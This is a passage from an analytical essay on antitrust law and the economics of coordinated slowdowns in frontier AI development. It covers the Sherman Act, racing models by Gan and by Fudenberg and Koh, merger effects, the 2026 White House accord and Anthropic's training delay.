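If the firms are spending too much, they could agree to spend less, but competition law exists largely to stop such agreements. If the two cloud companies in the example agreed to cut capacity from 8 gigawatts to 6, they would gain $4 billion a year and their customers would lose $14 billion.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals plainly agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. They judge more complicated arrangements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. An agreement to build fewer data centres to avoid a glut would be close to a plain agreement to limit output. An agreement not to train dangerous models until tests are ready is harder to classify.

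Safety isn't necessarily a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe work. The court held that the society couldn't defend its ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and saying that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company wouldn't wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI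 slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs argue that the slowdown gives subscribers less for their money (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But the Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and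 an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose rules for safety talks instead.

Antitrust specialists mostly dislike the idea too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel in November, and the most common answer was that the companies need guidance from the antitrust agencies but not an exemption. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought agencies should not weigh harm to competition against other kinds of benefits, because they lack the expertise.

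Under American law, companies may lobby together for a binding rule instead of privately agreeing to slow down, and obeying such a rule isn't a private agreement. A company may also slow down on its own as much as it likes. This is the form of restraint the law limits least, but it is also likely to be the least effective.

The effect of an agreed limit on laggards would depend on its form. A rule that let every firm expand by 10% a year would preserve the leader's advantage. A ceiling on how capable any model may be would let the others catch up, since it would constrain the leader first.

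### How much a common pace could achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify an agreed pace. In the paper, three labs start with models that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its compute into safety research and decides how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. Getting there earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

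A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard, roughly the danger added up over the period, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With Gan's numbers, that is 8.3% a month. The first term contains N because each lab counts only its own share of the harm, and the second is business stealing. A rule that moved all the labs together would remove both effects and leave only r, or 0.25% a month, so the labs would gladly accept delays that none would choose alone.

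In the model, racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule shared by all labs would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. Many of the model's inputs are assumptions.

| Number | Status |
|---|---|
| Three labs, 18 months at full speed, 75% chance of catastrophe | Taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Racing labs spend 50% of compute on capability research | Assumed |
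| Prize is half of the industry's final value; discount rate is 3% a year; compute doubles every six months | Assumed |
| A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 | Fitted, so that labs choose the assumed 50% |
| 69 months and a 6% chance under a common rule | Result |

The comparison is therefore between an assumed 18 months and a calculated 69 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would reduce it to about 4%, so the benefit would be much smaller. If full-speed development took less than about 13 months, the model couldn't explain why labs would choose to spend 50% on research.

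The 69-month pace is also close to a halt, with 0.06% of compute going to capability research. This pace maximizes the labs' own final value, a measure that leaves out foreign competitors and what customers would lose by waiting. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule takes 30 months and still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Complete openness would slow the labs to the same pace without any limit on research. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own work. Laggards would benefit most. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals.

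### Why one lab's restraint does less

If one of the three labs adopts the 0.06% pace alone, its rivals reduce their research only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement a common rule would bring. The other labs are still developing dangerous models, and the restrained lab has no protection from an accident at one of them.

Gan's formulas also show how each lab would fare. In the table, each lab has an ordinary business worth 100 and the prize is worth 300. The values allow for the chance of catastrophe and the delay.

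| | The lab that acts alone | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 48 | 48 |
| One slows to 0.06%, the others respond | 38 | 101 |
| All three follow the common rule | 158 | 158 |
| One breaks the common rule and races at 50% | 224 | 54 |

If one lab slows alone, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. Its expected value falls by only about a fifth, because it keeps its ordinary business and is safer than before. Lagging isn't fatal even in this model, but that assumes customers don't abandon a lab that arrives four years late. Most of the benefit of slowing goes to the lab's rivals, whose value doubles.

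All three labs would be far better off under a common rule, but each could gain by breaking it. A pledge to follow it would therefore need an outside enforcer or some way for the labs to punish each other for cheating.

### Whether labs could police each other

The labs in Gan's model choose their pace once and can't respond when a rival changes course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than firms can develop AI. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's AI stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle, and the risk grows as the AI rises further above that level.

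For restraint to last, the firms must at least prefer pacing together to racing together. Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 30% and reduces its rival's by 20%, that safety advances at 60% of full speed, and that the risk is constant once the firms have passed the safe level. The firms then prefer to pace together if the yearly risk of disaster is above

(1 − 0.6) × (30% − 20%) = 4%

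That isn't enough to guarantee restraint, because a firm that cheats gets the 30% without the 20% for a while. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research advances faster, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

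In the paper's version of pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits once it is far enough above the safe level. Lagging firms do better under this approach than under a rule that keeps every firm where it is, but the leader would have to accept losing its lead.

Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can use a new capability internally for some time before rivals learn of it can build a larger lead. An outside auditor who reported each lab's internal progress would help, and so would a government office that collected the information. Direct exchanges between the labs might also work, but they would give antitrust plaintiffs more evidence, because cartels, like safety agreements, depend on regular monitoring.

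### More racers or fewer

Merger policy also affects the pace of the race, because it helps determine how many firms compete. In the Tullock contest, a merger that reduces the number of firms from four to three lowers total spending from $750 billion to $667 billion. In Gan's model, the effect on speed is larger.

| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Months to the end point | Chance of catastrophe |
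|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab adds danger of its own, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) ask a slightly different question, which is what happens when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms. According to Gan's summary, the industry then devotes more of the pool to speed. An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows why. Firms compete for a prize, and each firm's expected share is proportional to what it spends on speed. Firms spend the rest of their resources on safety, and if their total safety spending is Z, they avoid disaster with probability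 Z / (Z + 10).

| | Total spent on speed | Total spent on safety | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms share 30 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Three firms share 30 | 23.1 | 6.9 | 41% |
| Two firms share 150 | 120 | 30 | 75% |

Adding a third firm makes everyone less safe, because each firm gets less of the benefit of its own caution. Giving the two firms more resources makes them safer in this case, even though the share they spend on speed rises from 67% to 80%. That would change if the extra resources also made the technology more dangerous, as more compute might.

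Mergers would still not be a good safety policy. With only two labs, customers would pay more and have less choice, and the risk in Gan's model would still be 53%. American officials see the number of labs as a strength. Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council said in March that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

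Exclusive compute deals can also change the number of firms in the race. While Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier, other cloud companies couldn't compete for the orders that later went to Oracle and CoreWeave. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over the exclusivity, but a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

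Regulators have considered several remedies but imposed few of them. In January 2025 FTC staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs could lock the labs in, partly because some required a lab to spend much of the investment on its investor's cloud. The US Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, in the case over its search monopoly, but later asked only for advance notice of new AI investments. The European Union's Data Act is due to ban charges for switching cloud supplier from January 2027, which would help laggards win customers from the largest clouds. That added competition might also give the leaders another reason to keep spending.

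### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee would provide further checks. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message as "police yourselves".

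The accord doesn't cover speed, so Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race. It could still make the labs safer. If its audits led every lab to raise the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to about 54%. Safer technology makes racing more attractive, so the labs would also increase capability research to 75% of compute, which would limit the fall. With the same safety effort and a common rule on pace, the chance would be about 4%.

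Under Fudenberg and Koh's model, the audits could also reassure each lab that its rivals weren't secretly racing, but the accord doesn't require the companies to publish the results. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards. American law is already more lenient toward qualifying joint work on standards than toward agreements on output, but using the meetings to agree on a pace would be risky.

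The accord probably has little effect on lagging firms for now. Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers didn't sign it. If Congress made it law, which the accord's text says may make sense, audit costs would burden a small lab more than Google.

### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic had made temporary changes to its pace by early September 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own capabilities research.

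The delay should set Anthropic back only slightly. If the company reached Gan's end point six weeks later than two equal rivals, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to 31%. The actual setback is probably much smaller, because its researchers can use the time for other work. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which in Gan's model would lower Anthropic's chance by about 0.2 percentage points.

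By the same reasoning, the delay does very little for safety unless other labs respond. It also differs from the restraint in Gan's example, where a lab gives up almost all of its capability research for years. Its main value may be as an offer to other labs. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where both racing and pacing are stable, a visible pause could persuade rivals that pacing is possible, if they can verify the pause. A matching delay by OpenAI or Google would be some evidence that the labs can slow down without a binding rule, but the plaintiffs in California would probably cite it as evidence of an agreement.
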